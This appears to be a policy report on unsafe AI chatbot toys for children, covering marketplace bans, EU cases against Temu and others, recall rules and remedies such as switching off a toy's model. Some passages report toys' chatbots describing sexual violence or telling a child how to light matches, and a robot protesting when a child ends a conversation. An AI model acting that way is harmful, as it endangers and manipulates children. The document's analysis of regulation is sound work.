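The age setting could do more harm before any case reaches court. If a marketplace's software requires a children's product certificate only when the setting is 12 or lower, a seller who enters 16 can list the product without one. An authority that searches for children's toys by age setting would also miss the bear.

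The coalition asked both companies to correct listings that give contradictory ages. This could backfire if the seller resolves the contradiction by changing the title to 16+. The bear would be the same, but the inspector would have lost the best evidence of whom the seller was marketing it to. An inspector should therefore save a dated copy of the whole page, including the age settings, before contacting anyone. The marketplace should also ask the seller why a plush bear that speaks in a child's voice is listed for 16-year-olds.

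### How Amazon and eBay replied

The coalition asked for answers by Christmas, and both companies had acted within 11 days. By 2 December Amazon had removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in their tests, according to Tangermann's (2026) *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. Amazon replied publicly that brands need prior approval to sell AI toys. It also said it would not sell the toys in California once the state's ban applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

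eBay's new policy prohibits toys "designed or advertised for children" that connect to a companion AI chatbot, a spokesperson told reporters, as Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*, recounts. Because the policy mentions advertising, the words "for kids 3+" should be enough to bring a toy under it, whatever its age setting.

eBay's ban is worldwide, whereas Verghese reports that Amazon's removals cover only the United States and Canada. A family in Lyon or Manchester could therefore still find a bear on Amazon that the company had taken off its American site.

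Both policies cover a whole category, so a seller can't evade them by changing the bear's brand name, as they might if toys were removed one by one. The seller could instead call it a "smart" or "interactive" bear and leave the chatbot out of the listing. That would hide the toy from some searches, but it would also hide its main selling point from parents.

*Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys* (Hale, 2026) reports that the technology site Meikuio searched Amazon's American store on 3 December for eight named toys and similar products, and still found some AI toys labelled for children. This was a single search by a little-known site while Amazon was still removing listings, so it doesn't show how well the policy will work. Toys that remain on sale may also have Amazon's approval, but shoppers can't check this unless Amazon publishes a list of approved toys.

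A category policy also removes better toys along with worse ones. Amazon took down Miko's robots, and Miko told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report had named it as having the most consistent guardrails. PIRG also found that the Miko 3 protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation, and that parents could switch its chatbot off completely. If Amazon's approval process works, Miko should be one of the first companies to pass it.

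### What the failure rates measure

Several organisations have measured how often products on marketplaces break the rules. Their results range from 30% to 89%, largely because they chose different products and counted different faults.

| Who checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings on 35 marketplaces | 42% lacked required information |
| ITIF, 2025 | 23 products with US safety warnings | 7 (30%) on Temu, Shein or AliExpress, as originals or copies |
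| Consumer groups in France, Denmark and Germany, 2025 | 81 products from Temu and Shein | 59 (73%) failed European safety standards |
| Toy Industries of Europe, 2025 | 70 toys from seven marketplaces | 86% had direct safety risks |
| Toy Association | Toys from Shein and Temu | 89% raised significant safety concerns |

Soares reports the consumer groups' result, which would mean a true failure rate of roughly 62% to 81% for the kinds of product they bought if they had picked the 81 products at random. But consumer groups usually test products they have reason to suspect, and these groups belong to BEUC, which campaigns for stricter duties on marketplaces. Even if their laboratory results are sound, they may exaggerate how common the faults are.

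ITIF reports that 89% of the toys in a Toy Association sample raised concerns and more than 70% failed at least one laboratory test. Faulty labels or warnings may explain the difference. ITIF's article doesn't give the number of toys, so readers can't calculate the margin of error from it. The association's members compete with the sellers on Shein and Temu.

Toy Industries of Europe has the same conflict of interest and chose some of its toys because they looked risky. It presented the rise in failures from 80% in 2024 to 86% in 2025 as a sign that EU efforts had fallen short. In a sample of 70, that rise is about four toys, so it could easily be chance. The failed toys from 2024 that were still on sale are better evidence for its claim.

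The Commission had the least apparent motive to report a high figure, but it checked the information on the listing pages rather than the products. A listing could pass that check even if the toy had loose magnets. None of these studies measured how often talking toys give dangerous answers.

A fair comparison between marketplaces would require buying the same number of randomly chosen toys from each and sending them all to one laboratory. Until somebody does that, the studies support only the narrower conclusion that people who look for unsafe goods on these marketplaces find them easily, including goods that somebody has already reported.

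### The case against Temu

An authority can order a marketplace to remove one listing, but the European Commission can also act on how the whole marketplace works. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess at least once a year how their services could spread illegal content, including offers of illegal products. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

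The case followed complaints by consumer groups. In 2024 BEUC complained to the Commission about Temu, while 17 members and other consumer organisations took the same complaint to national authorities, according to BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*.

In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for breaching Article 34. It had already criticised Temu's risk assessment in July 2025 for relying on general industry information instead of evidence from Temu's own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers on Temu were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics.

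In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan for putting this right. EUbusiness' *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine* (2026) lists five measures:

- analyse the risks specific to Temu's own platform;
- use reliable measurements to find out whether its safeguards reduce illegal content;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommendations help to spread illegal goods;
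- examine how sellers and others manipulate the platform to promote them.

Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The plan mostly commits Temu to studying its problems. A better assessment could show that banned toys keep reappearing, but it would not prevent this.

On 17 November the European Commission addressed that second problem in a preliminary finding that Temu had breached Article 35. It identified weaknesses in Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers. Temu asks for test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check those it receives, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

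Temu classes toys and electronics as high-risk but doesn't prioritize them in physical checks, and it often fails to follow up on the results of spot checks. According to FinWave Japan, Temu also did not add inspections or human moderators as listings grew. Temu's moderation focuses more on whether the information in a listing follows its terms than on whether the product is safe, so a properly completed listing for an unsafe toy bear could pass.

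Temu told Soares that it "respectfully disagrees" and has invested heavily in compliance systems and staff. It expects to reach an amicable solution with the Commission. The investment may be real, but Article 35 requires measures that work, and heavy spending doesn't prove that they do. Temu would also need to explain why it didn't check toys first after identifying them as a high risk.

The Commission criticised Temu's safeguards while Temu still had months to finish the new assessment. Temu could more reasonably complain about this timing, but its duty to have safeguards is separate from its duty to complete the assessment, and it did not need a perfect assessment to know that closing one of a seller's storefronts leaves the others open.

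The November findings are preliminary, and Temu can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can order changes and fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026). Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, had revenue of about $54 billion in 2024, so the maximum fine could be around $3 billion if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover.

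An order requiring Temu to penalize sellers rather than individual storefronts would affect every kind of product on the site, including AI toys nobody has tested yet. But the Commission took about two years to go from BEUC's complaint to the first fine. A national authority with a recording of a dangerous AI teddy bear should therefore order the toy's removal now and send the evidence to the Commission for the larger case.

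### Shein and AliExpress

The Commission has also brought cases against two of Temu's competitors. It opened one against AliExpress in March 2024 and preliminarily found in June 2025 that the company had underestimated the risk of illegal products and had not properly enforced its own penalties against traders who repeatedly posted illegal content. This is similar to the complaint about Temu's storefronts.

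At the same time, the Commission made a set of AliExpress's promises legally binding, including promises to improve how it detects illegal products and checks traders. If AliExpress breaks these promises, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

The Commission opened its formal case against Shein in February 2026. It is investigating Shein's measures against illegal products, its recommendation system, and features that may be addictive. Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

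The problem may extend beyond the marketplaces in these cases. Soares reports that BEUC analysed the risk assessments of large marketplaces and concluded in November 2026 that the marketplaces tend to underestimate the risks from illegal and unsafe products. BEUC relied on the companies' own reports, so its analysis is better evidence of how they describe their safeguards than of how well the safeguards work.

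### Buying the bear again

An inspector who suspects that a removed toy bear is back on sale should buy one from the new listing. Buying one of each of the roughly 50 AI toys the coalition found would cost about $2,250, at $45 each. Testing costs more, but a relisted toy may not need another 100 hours of conversation, because the inspector can first compare it with the original.

A talking bear is easier to recognise than a drill in one respect, because it still needs an app and a server after a new seller changes its name, box and fur colour. If two bears use the same app and send data to the same server address, they probably come from the same maker. The inspector should then ask the second bear the questions that produced dangerous answers from the first.

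The FCC's public database usually includes photographs of the inside of a certified device. If the maker certified the whole bear and not just its Wi-Fi module, the inspector can also compare the bear's circuit board with those photographs.

### Searching by photograph

Image-matching software reduces a photograph to a short code that stays similar when someone crops or resizes the picture. An authority can compare the code for the banned bear with those for new listings. The European Commission already runs a web crawler that searches for dangerous products reported on its Safety Gate portal. The General Product Safety Regulation requires marketplaces to give authorities' search tools access to their pages, and to let authorities copy the data if technical barriers block those tools.

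Even accurate software can produce many false matches. Suppose a marketplace has a million toy listings, 20 of which are copies of the banned bear. If the software finds all 20 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other listings, an inspector will have about 1,020 pages to check, and only one in 51 will be a real copy. Checking them all at two minutes a page would take about 34 hours.

The inspector could search only the listings that mention AI, a chatbot or an app. If there are 5,000 of those, false matches fall to about five. Any copies that don't mention the chatbot would need a separate search.

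A photograph that matches an old listing is a reason to buy the toy and test it, but it doesn't prove that the toy is dangerous, because sellers often use the factory's pictures and the same plush bear may come with or without a chatbot. Image-matching software will also miss the bear if the seller takes new photographs, so the search should include the app's name and unusual phrases from the old listing.

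### Banning the seller and checking again

After confirming that a banned bear is back on sale, the inspector should ask the marketplace which other storefronts share the seller's identity document, bank account, telephone number or return address. The marketplace can compare these records much more easily than an authority can trace them from outside. It can then count every storefront's breaches against the same seller and suspend all the storefronts together.

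Shops that share a detail don't always have the same owner. Hundreds of honest sellers may use the same warehouse for returns, while a shared bank account is much stronger evidence. The marketplace should give the seller a chance to explain before closing every shop, unless a toy is dangerous enough to need immediate removal.

The inspector should also check that removed listings stay down. The bunny's listing reportedly returned after about 48 hours, so the first check could be on the third day, with others after a week, a month and three months. The inspector should search other marketplaces too, because the drill and the water heater in ITIF's study disappeared from Amazon and copies appeared elsewhere.

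ITIF wants the CPSC to publish safety figures for each marketplace, and a good one to include would be the share of removed products that return. This figure would avoid much of the selection problem in the existing studies, because each marketplace would be measured on products it had already removed. A marketplace could still look good by removing very little, so the CPSC should also publish the number of removals. With 200 removed listings from a marketplace, the CPSC could estimate the return rate to within about seven percentage points.

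## Recalling devices that are already in homes

Removing a listing does not protect families who have already bought the toy. Amazon took down the Luocute bunny twice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), but anyone who bought one before either removal may still have it at home. Making those bunnies safe requires finding their owners or changing the toys remotely.

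### Ordering a recall or negotiating one

In the EU, an authority that finds the Lyon bear dangerous first tells the responsible business to correct the problem. It must normally give the business at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in an emergency. If the business does nothing, the authority must make sure someone withdraws or recalls the bear, which is hard if the only business it can identify is a seller in Shenzhen who doesn't reply.

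American recalls are mostly negotiated. Murray (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes virtually all of the CPSC's recalls as voluntary. The agency can order a recall only after a formal hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court, as Amazon did. Companies have a reason to agree quickly. If a company reports a hazard and starts a recall within 20 working days, the agency's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is defective. An injured customer's lawyer might use such a finding against the company.

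A company that doesn't want a recall can often delay one for a long time. Between January and October 2023 the CPSC sent 2,164 notices of violation and recommended a recall in 336 of those cases. Murray found that companies had recalled only a handful of those products by the end of the year, though some had received their notices only a few weeks earlier. That year the agency also issued 38 public warnings about products whose companies wouldn't cooperate or didn't reply, and 35 of those products were imported.

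Delays also occur when the company is well known and easy to find. In May 2018 a medical examiner told the CPSC about a two-year-old who had died with a toy pacifier from a Calico Critters set in her airway. The company recalled 3.2 million of the toys in March 2023, nearly five years later.

The CPSC is unlikely to negotiate a recall of the Los Angeles bear over its answers, because the acting chairman's view is that the agency cannot judge a toy's speech. The agency could still seek a recall if the bear had a dangerous battery or had never passed the required toy tests. The maker or a marketplace can also offer refunds without waiting for the agency.

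### Telling the families

The recall rules in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation also cover toys. A business that recalls a product must directly contact every affected buyer it can identify, and a marketplace must contact everyone who bought the product through its site. This helps the Lyon family because the marketplace still has their email address after the seller closes its account. But the marketplace only has to tell them about the recall. The family is entitled to a refund only from the business responsible for the recall, which may have disappeared.

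The regulation also controls the wording of the notice. The notice must be headed "Product safety recall", show a picture of the product and explain the danger. It must not use words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported an accident. American notices routinely include that last detail. CPSC's *SHEIN Distribution Corporation Recalls Baby Rattle and Teether Toy Sets*, from November 2026, lists injuries as "None reported", although small parts of the rattle could choke a baby.

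Toys are often presents, so a recall email may reach the grandmother who bought the toy instead of the child's parents. The maker of an AI toy can reach them more reliably through the toy's app, which is on the phone of a parent who lives with the child. It can send a warning through the app and keep the toy from talking until a parent has opened the warning. A French authority has no access to the app, so it needs the maker's cooperation for both steps.

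### How an alert crosses borders

The EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway use a system called Safety Gate to warn each other about dangerous non-food products. If the French authority finds that the bear presents a serious risk and acts against it, the authority must report the measure through Safety Gate without delay. The European Commission checks the report, passes it to the other countries and publishes a version of it. Authorities in those countries then look for the bear in their own markets and record what they did about it.

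The Commission counted 4,137 alerts in 2024, the highest number since the system began in 2003, and about 15% concerned toys. National authorities reported 4,279 follow-up actions, only about one per alert in a system of 30 countries, although many products never reach most of those countries.

The French alert has no legal force in Los Angeles or, since Brexit, in Manchester. Britain runs its own product safety database and publishes alerts. The CPSC sometimes announces a recall jointly with the Canadian and Mexican authorities. The OECD's GlobalRecalls portal collects notices from many countries, so an American investigator could find the alert there, but would have to look for it.

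An alert normally identifies a product by its brand, model number, barcode and photograph. For an AI toy, the authority should add the app's name and the server's address, which still help identify the toy if another trader renames it.

### How many people respond

Most owners of a recalled product don't return it. CPSC staff told a workshop in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The overall figure was higher because shops can send back unsold stock. Electrical Safety First, a British charity, puts the usual success rate for recalled electrical goods at 10% to 20%.

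Some of the missing products are no longer dangerous, because people throw broken toys away without telling anyone. But in research for the European Commission, about a third of consumers kept using a product after seeing a recall notice for it.

WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports the recall of more than 101,000 magnetic toy robots bought on Amazon between April 2025 and August 2026. At a 6% response rate, the owners of about 95,000 robots would do nothing. The real rate may be higher because Amazon can write to every buyer.

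The price of a toy also affects the response to a recall. Few people will spend half an hour claiming $10 for a rattle, so sellers now often let buyers dispose of cheap toys at home. Shein only asks its customers to confirm disposal. Under CPSC's *GBYMIUY Recalls Magnetic Stick Figure Toy Sets*, buyers must throw the toys away and email a photo to an Outlook address. Under CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled*, buyers must cut the strings of a teether, write "DESTROYED" on it and send a photo to receive $5.40. The company in CPSC's *Magnetopia Recalls Magnetic Building Cubes and Blocks* pays for return shipping and gives a full refund.

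A photo is weak proof, since a buyer could photograph the toy and then give it back to the child. The maker of an AI toy can measure a recall much better, because its server records every toy that connects. If 10,000 toys connected in the week before the notice and 9,400 in the week after, the recall has done very little. An authority should ask for these weekly counts and check that a toy in its own laboratory appears in the records.

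### Lead paint, hoverboards, phones and power banks

In the summer of 2007 the American company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and parts, and Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States alone. All had been made in China with paint that contained too much lead. A laboratory could have found the lead before the toys were sold, and this was the main argument for the compulsory third-party tests that Congress introduced in 2008. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013, none of them for lead. The tests probably explain part of the drop, though the scandal had also frightened companies into checking their suppliers. If a recall exposes a fault that a cheap test can detect, lawmakers should require the test before sale, but no such test exists yet for what AI devices say in conversation.

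Hoverboards, two-wheeled electric boards that were popular presents in 2015, had lithium batteries that could catch fire. By early December 2015, British inspectors had examined more than 17,000 at ports and airports and detained 88% of them as unsafe. In January 2016 Amazon offered a refund to everyone who had bought one. The safety company UL published a test standard, UL 2272, and in February the CPSC warned makers, importers and retailers that boards should meet it. Ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards in July, about six months after Amazon offered refunds. Marketplaces could likewise choose to refund buyers of unsafe AI toys before an official recall.

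Samsung used software to enforce a recall in 2016. Batteries in its new Galaxy Note 7 phone were catching fire, including some in replacement phones. The company and the CPSC recalled all 1.9 million phones sold in the United States. In December, after owners had returned about 93% of them, Samsung announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging. European owners received updates that capped the charge, first at 60% and later at 30%.

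The update made the remaining phones almost useless, but 93% had already been returned by then. Those owners had expensive phones, read about the fires every day and often had a contract with a phone company that knew their address. Even so, no letter or advertisement had persuaded the owners of the other 7%, about 133,000 of the 1.9 million phones. Remote software is most useful for people who ignore a recall notice, and they will be the majority of people who own a $45 bear.

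In June 2025, Anker recalled about 1.16 million portable chargers in the United States after 19 reports of fires and explosions. Within days, Anker and another company, Romoss, recalled about 1.2 million more in China. Chinese media traced the suspect battery cells to one supplier, Amprius (Wuxi), which also sold to other brands. An authority that finds a dangerous charger should therefore ask who made the cells and who else bought them. For a talking bear, it should ask which company runs the server software and which other toys use it.

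### A banned doll and a recalled watch

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that answered questions by looking them up on the internet. It connected to a phone by Bluetooth without a password or any other check, so a stranger within about ten metres could listen through the doll and talk to the child. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, banned the doll under a law against listening devices disguised as everyday objects.

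The law banned owning such a device as well as selling one. The agency told parents to destroy the doll and offered a form on which a waste disposal site could certify that they had. It promised not to take action against parents, although illegal possession could in theory lead to prison. The ban was effective in that it applied to dolls already in homes without anyone having to find the manufacturer. But it provided no refund, and parents who wanted their money back had to claim it from the shop.

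The German rule still exists in a newer law, and it could apply to an AI bear that sends audio to a server without the family noticing. A bear that records only while the child holds down a button would probably be lawful under this rule, even if its answers were dangerous.

The Safe-KID-One was a children's tracking watch from the German company ENOX. Iceland reported it through Safety Gate in early 2019 and called for the watches to be recalled from users. The watch's app exchanged data with the server without encryption, and the server did not check who was asking for the data. A stranger could locate a child, talk to the child through the watch, or make the watch call another number. ENOX objected that the test was unfair and that the German regulator had allowed the watch on sale a year earlier.

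Iceland's alert was an early use of a product recall against a data risk, and it showed that an authority can recall a physical device because of a fault on a server. The legal basis was weaker than it would be now, since the detailed cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment did not apply until August 2025. The recall was also a debatable remedy, because ENOX could have repaired the server without anyone returning a watch. However, the authority would then have had to check the repair and trust the company to maintain it.

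### What happened to Kumma after the test

PIRG published its first test of FoloToy's Kumma bear on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told reporters that FoloToy had violated its policies but did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

FoloToy then stopped sales for a safety audit. *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (Minnis, 2025) reports that an AI toymaker had halted sales of all its products, not just the one that failed. That was a sensible precaution, because a company's toys may share a server and filters. Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy changed the Kumma bear after the audit. The bear was back on sale about a week after the halt, with a different model provider.

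A week is enough time to write better instructions and add a filter, but it is short for a thorough test. A 100-hour conversation test on one bear takes more than four days, even running day and night, and FoloToy would have had to repeat it after every correction. The company could have run several tests at once, but it did not publish a measured failure rate.

Kumma did better when PIRG retested it a year later, which is the best available evidence that a maker can repair a talking toy without a recall. But the retest doesn't show how the bear behaved between the two tests, and families who already owned one in November 2025 had no independent way to know whether or when it had become safe.

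The sequence began with a consumer group's report and a decision by OpenAI, a supplier, which acted within a day. At that point, an EU authority would normally still be waiting for the company's comments.

### Why Alilo's bunny is a warning

Alilo, the maker of the plastic bunny, had also promised a review after its toy failed PIRG's tests in 2025. That December, OpenAI told reporters it was investigating Alilo and checking whether the bunny used OpenAI's models, according to Ars Technica. A year later, the bunny was still talking, and it failed PIRG's tests again.

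Two toys are too few to show why one repair worked and the other did not. A plausible explanation is that FoloToy faced more immediate pressure than Alilo, because it lost its model supplier and stopped its own sales within days. FoloToy may also have built a better filter. Either way, an authority should keep its warning to parents in place until the toy passes a retest.

Alilo charges a monthly subscription for the bunny's chatbot, so it knows which accounts are active. It can probably contact the families who hold them, and it could stop charging them while it repairs the filter. A toy with a subscription should therefore be easier to recall than one sold for a single payment.

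### What the shops did in late 2026

Retailers first withdrew individual toys. NBC News bought a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, from Amazon and got it to describe sexual violence and executions. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reported that Walmart, Target and Macy's promised to remove the cat after NBC contacted them, but that Amazon did not respond and was still selling it on 17 November. A few days later, Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled toys that PIRG had flagged.

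Amazon's wider removals in early December included toys from Contixo and Alilo. Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Walmart's online store had offered the cat in November, so either the controls failed to block it or the requirements did not cover what a toy says.

These withdrawals are unusually fast for product safety, and they cost the retailers some Christmas sales, but they protect only future buyers. Verghese records that in November the child safety coalition had also asked Amazon and eBay to warn existing owners and offer refunds. The policies the two companies announced in December concern what sellers may list.

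A warning would be cheap, since both companies have their customers' email addresses. Refunds would cost more, but probably less than the number of toys sold suggests. If a marketplace had sold 10,000 bears at $45, refunding them all would cost $450,000, but if only 6% of families asked for refunds, it would cost $27,000. A retailer could reasonably object to refunding a toy that no authority has found unlawful. Amazon refunded hoverboards before any recall, but people could see pictures of them burning, whereas the harm from a talking toy is less visible and more disputed.

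### Four remedies for the bear

Suppose the French authority has a recording in which the Lyon bear tells a four-year-old how to light a match, and 10,000 families own the same model. The table compares what the authority could try to obtain.

| Remedy | Who can start it | How fast | How to verify it | What the child is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Maker, importer or marketplace, or an authority's order | Weeks or months | Returned toys or photos, and a fall in connections to the server | No bear, or a bear that should be in the bin |
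| Software fix | Maker or app developer | Hours to weeks | Repeated conversation tests | The same bear with safer answers |
| Switching off the model | Maker, app developer or model provider | Minutes once they decide | Bears in a laboratory stop answering | A soft toy that doesn't talk |
| Sales ban | Legislature, authority or marketplace | Two working days for an EU order to a marketplace, months for a statute | Test purchases | The same bear with the same answers |

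Of these remedies, only a refund gets rid of the bear's physical hazards. Improving the model's answers or switching it off won't fix a battery that overheats. Refunds also give families back the money they paid for a toy that wasn't fit to sell. Their weakness is that few buyers respond. A maker that expects only 6% to do so might offer refunds because they would cost less than repairing the bear properly.

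A software repair reaches every connected bear, including those whose owners never read a notice. In the EU, though, the General Product Safety Regulation requires a maker that recalls the bear to offer owners a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund, unless the alternatives are impossible or disproportionately expensive. Parents who no longer trust the bear can therefore ask for a refund.

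Proving that the fix works is harder than installing it, because the authority has to repeat the long conversation tests after the fix and again whenever the model changes.

Switching off the model is much faster and easier to check. A laboratory can test whether a bear that used to answer still does, though it should try several in case the maker has disconnected only some. The bear also stops sending new recordings if the maker closes the whole service. Recordings already on the server stay there, so the authority has to ask for their deletion separately.

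An authority may struggle to order the switch-off. EU market surveillance law lets authorities require restrictions on access to an online interface when nothing else would remove a serious risk. The definition of an online interface includes apps, so a French authority could argue that it covers the bear's app. The definition less clearly covers the server, and a company in Shenzhen might ignore the order anyway. The authority could ask Apple and Google to remove the app from their French stores. New owners then couldn't set the bear up, but bears that families had already connected would probably keep talking.

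The effect on the child also deserves some weight. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children aged 5 to 10, would stop working. Parents posted videos of their children crying, and the company wrote a letter to help them explain the loss. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot without its servers. Moxie was not dangerous, and a dangerous toy should be shut off even if that distresses a few children. But if a bear only needs a better filter, the maker could have it play recorded stories during the repair. Parents should get a day's notice if the danger allows it.

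A sales ban does not protect children who already have the bear. California's ban, for example, does not require anyone to buy back the bears sold this Christmas. A ban is still worth having, because every new sale adds another family that somebody must later find.

To illustrate how much speed and response rates matter, suppose each of the 10,000 bears has one conversation a day and 1% of conversations include a dangerous answer.

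| What happens | Dangerous conversations in 60 days |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only a sales ban | 6,000 |
| Refund after 30 days, and 6% of families give up the bear | 5,820 |
| Refund after 30 days, and half of families give up the bear | 4,500 |
| Software fix after 14 days cuts the failure rate to 0.1% | 1,860 |
| Model off after one day, for good | 100 |
| Model off after one day, then an equally unsafe one a week later | 5,300 |

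The refund does badly even if half of the families respond, because the bears keep talking for a month before the notice arrives. The fix does well only if it works, and if it only halved the failure rate, the total would be 3,700. For a bear with a behavioural fault, the authority should therefore seek first to have it switched off, then to have a tested repair made, and should seek a refund for any family that wants one. For a battery fault, it should go straight to the refund and the return of the toy, and use the app to find the owners.

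### When the maker moves to another model

A switch-off is most likely to fail in the way shown in the last row of the table. A maker that loses its account with one provider can move to another or run an open-weight model on a rented server. The bears can then start talking again the following week without the families doing anything, perhaps with a model that nobody has tested for children.

A rule that forbade makers to replace a failed model could block the best repair. Kumma's maker switched model providers, and the bear passed its retest a year later. The danger comes from reconnecting the bears before anyone has checked the new version.

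An authority can reduce this risk by prohibiting open-ended conversations between the bear and children, whatever model produces them, until the maker has submitted test results for the new configuration and the authority has checked a sample. If the order only banned a particular model, the maker could easily comply without making the toy safer. The maker should also have to name the new provider and report any later change.

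The authority then needs to find out if the maker reconnects the bears early. It can leave a few switched on in a laboratory and play each one a question through a loudspeaker every hour. If a bear answers, the authority will know the same day, and the new transcript will be evidence that the maker broke the order. Three bears would cost $135. They should come from different sellers and use ordinary family accounts, so that the maker cannot easily recognise them and leave only those bears silent.

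Model providers could help by telling each other which toymakers they have suspended and why. Competitors sharing such a list would have to take care not to breach competition law, and a toymaker listed wrongly would need a way to be removed. An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing its own order, which any provider can check before accepting a new customer. Publishing the order would not stop a toymaker that runs an open-weight model itself. The authority can ask the company hosting that toymaker's server to disconnect it, but if that fails, the authority has to go back to warning families one by one.
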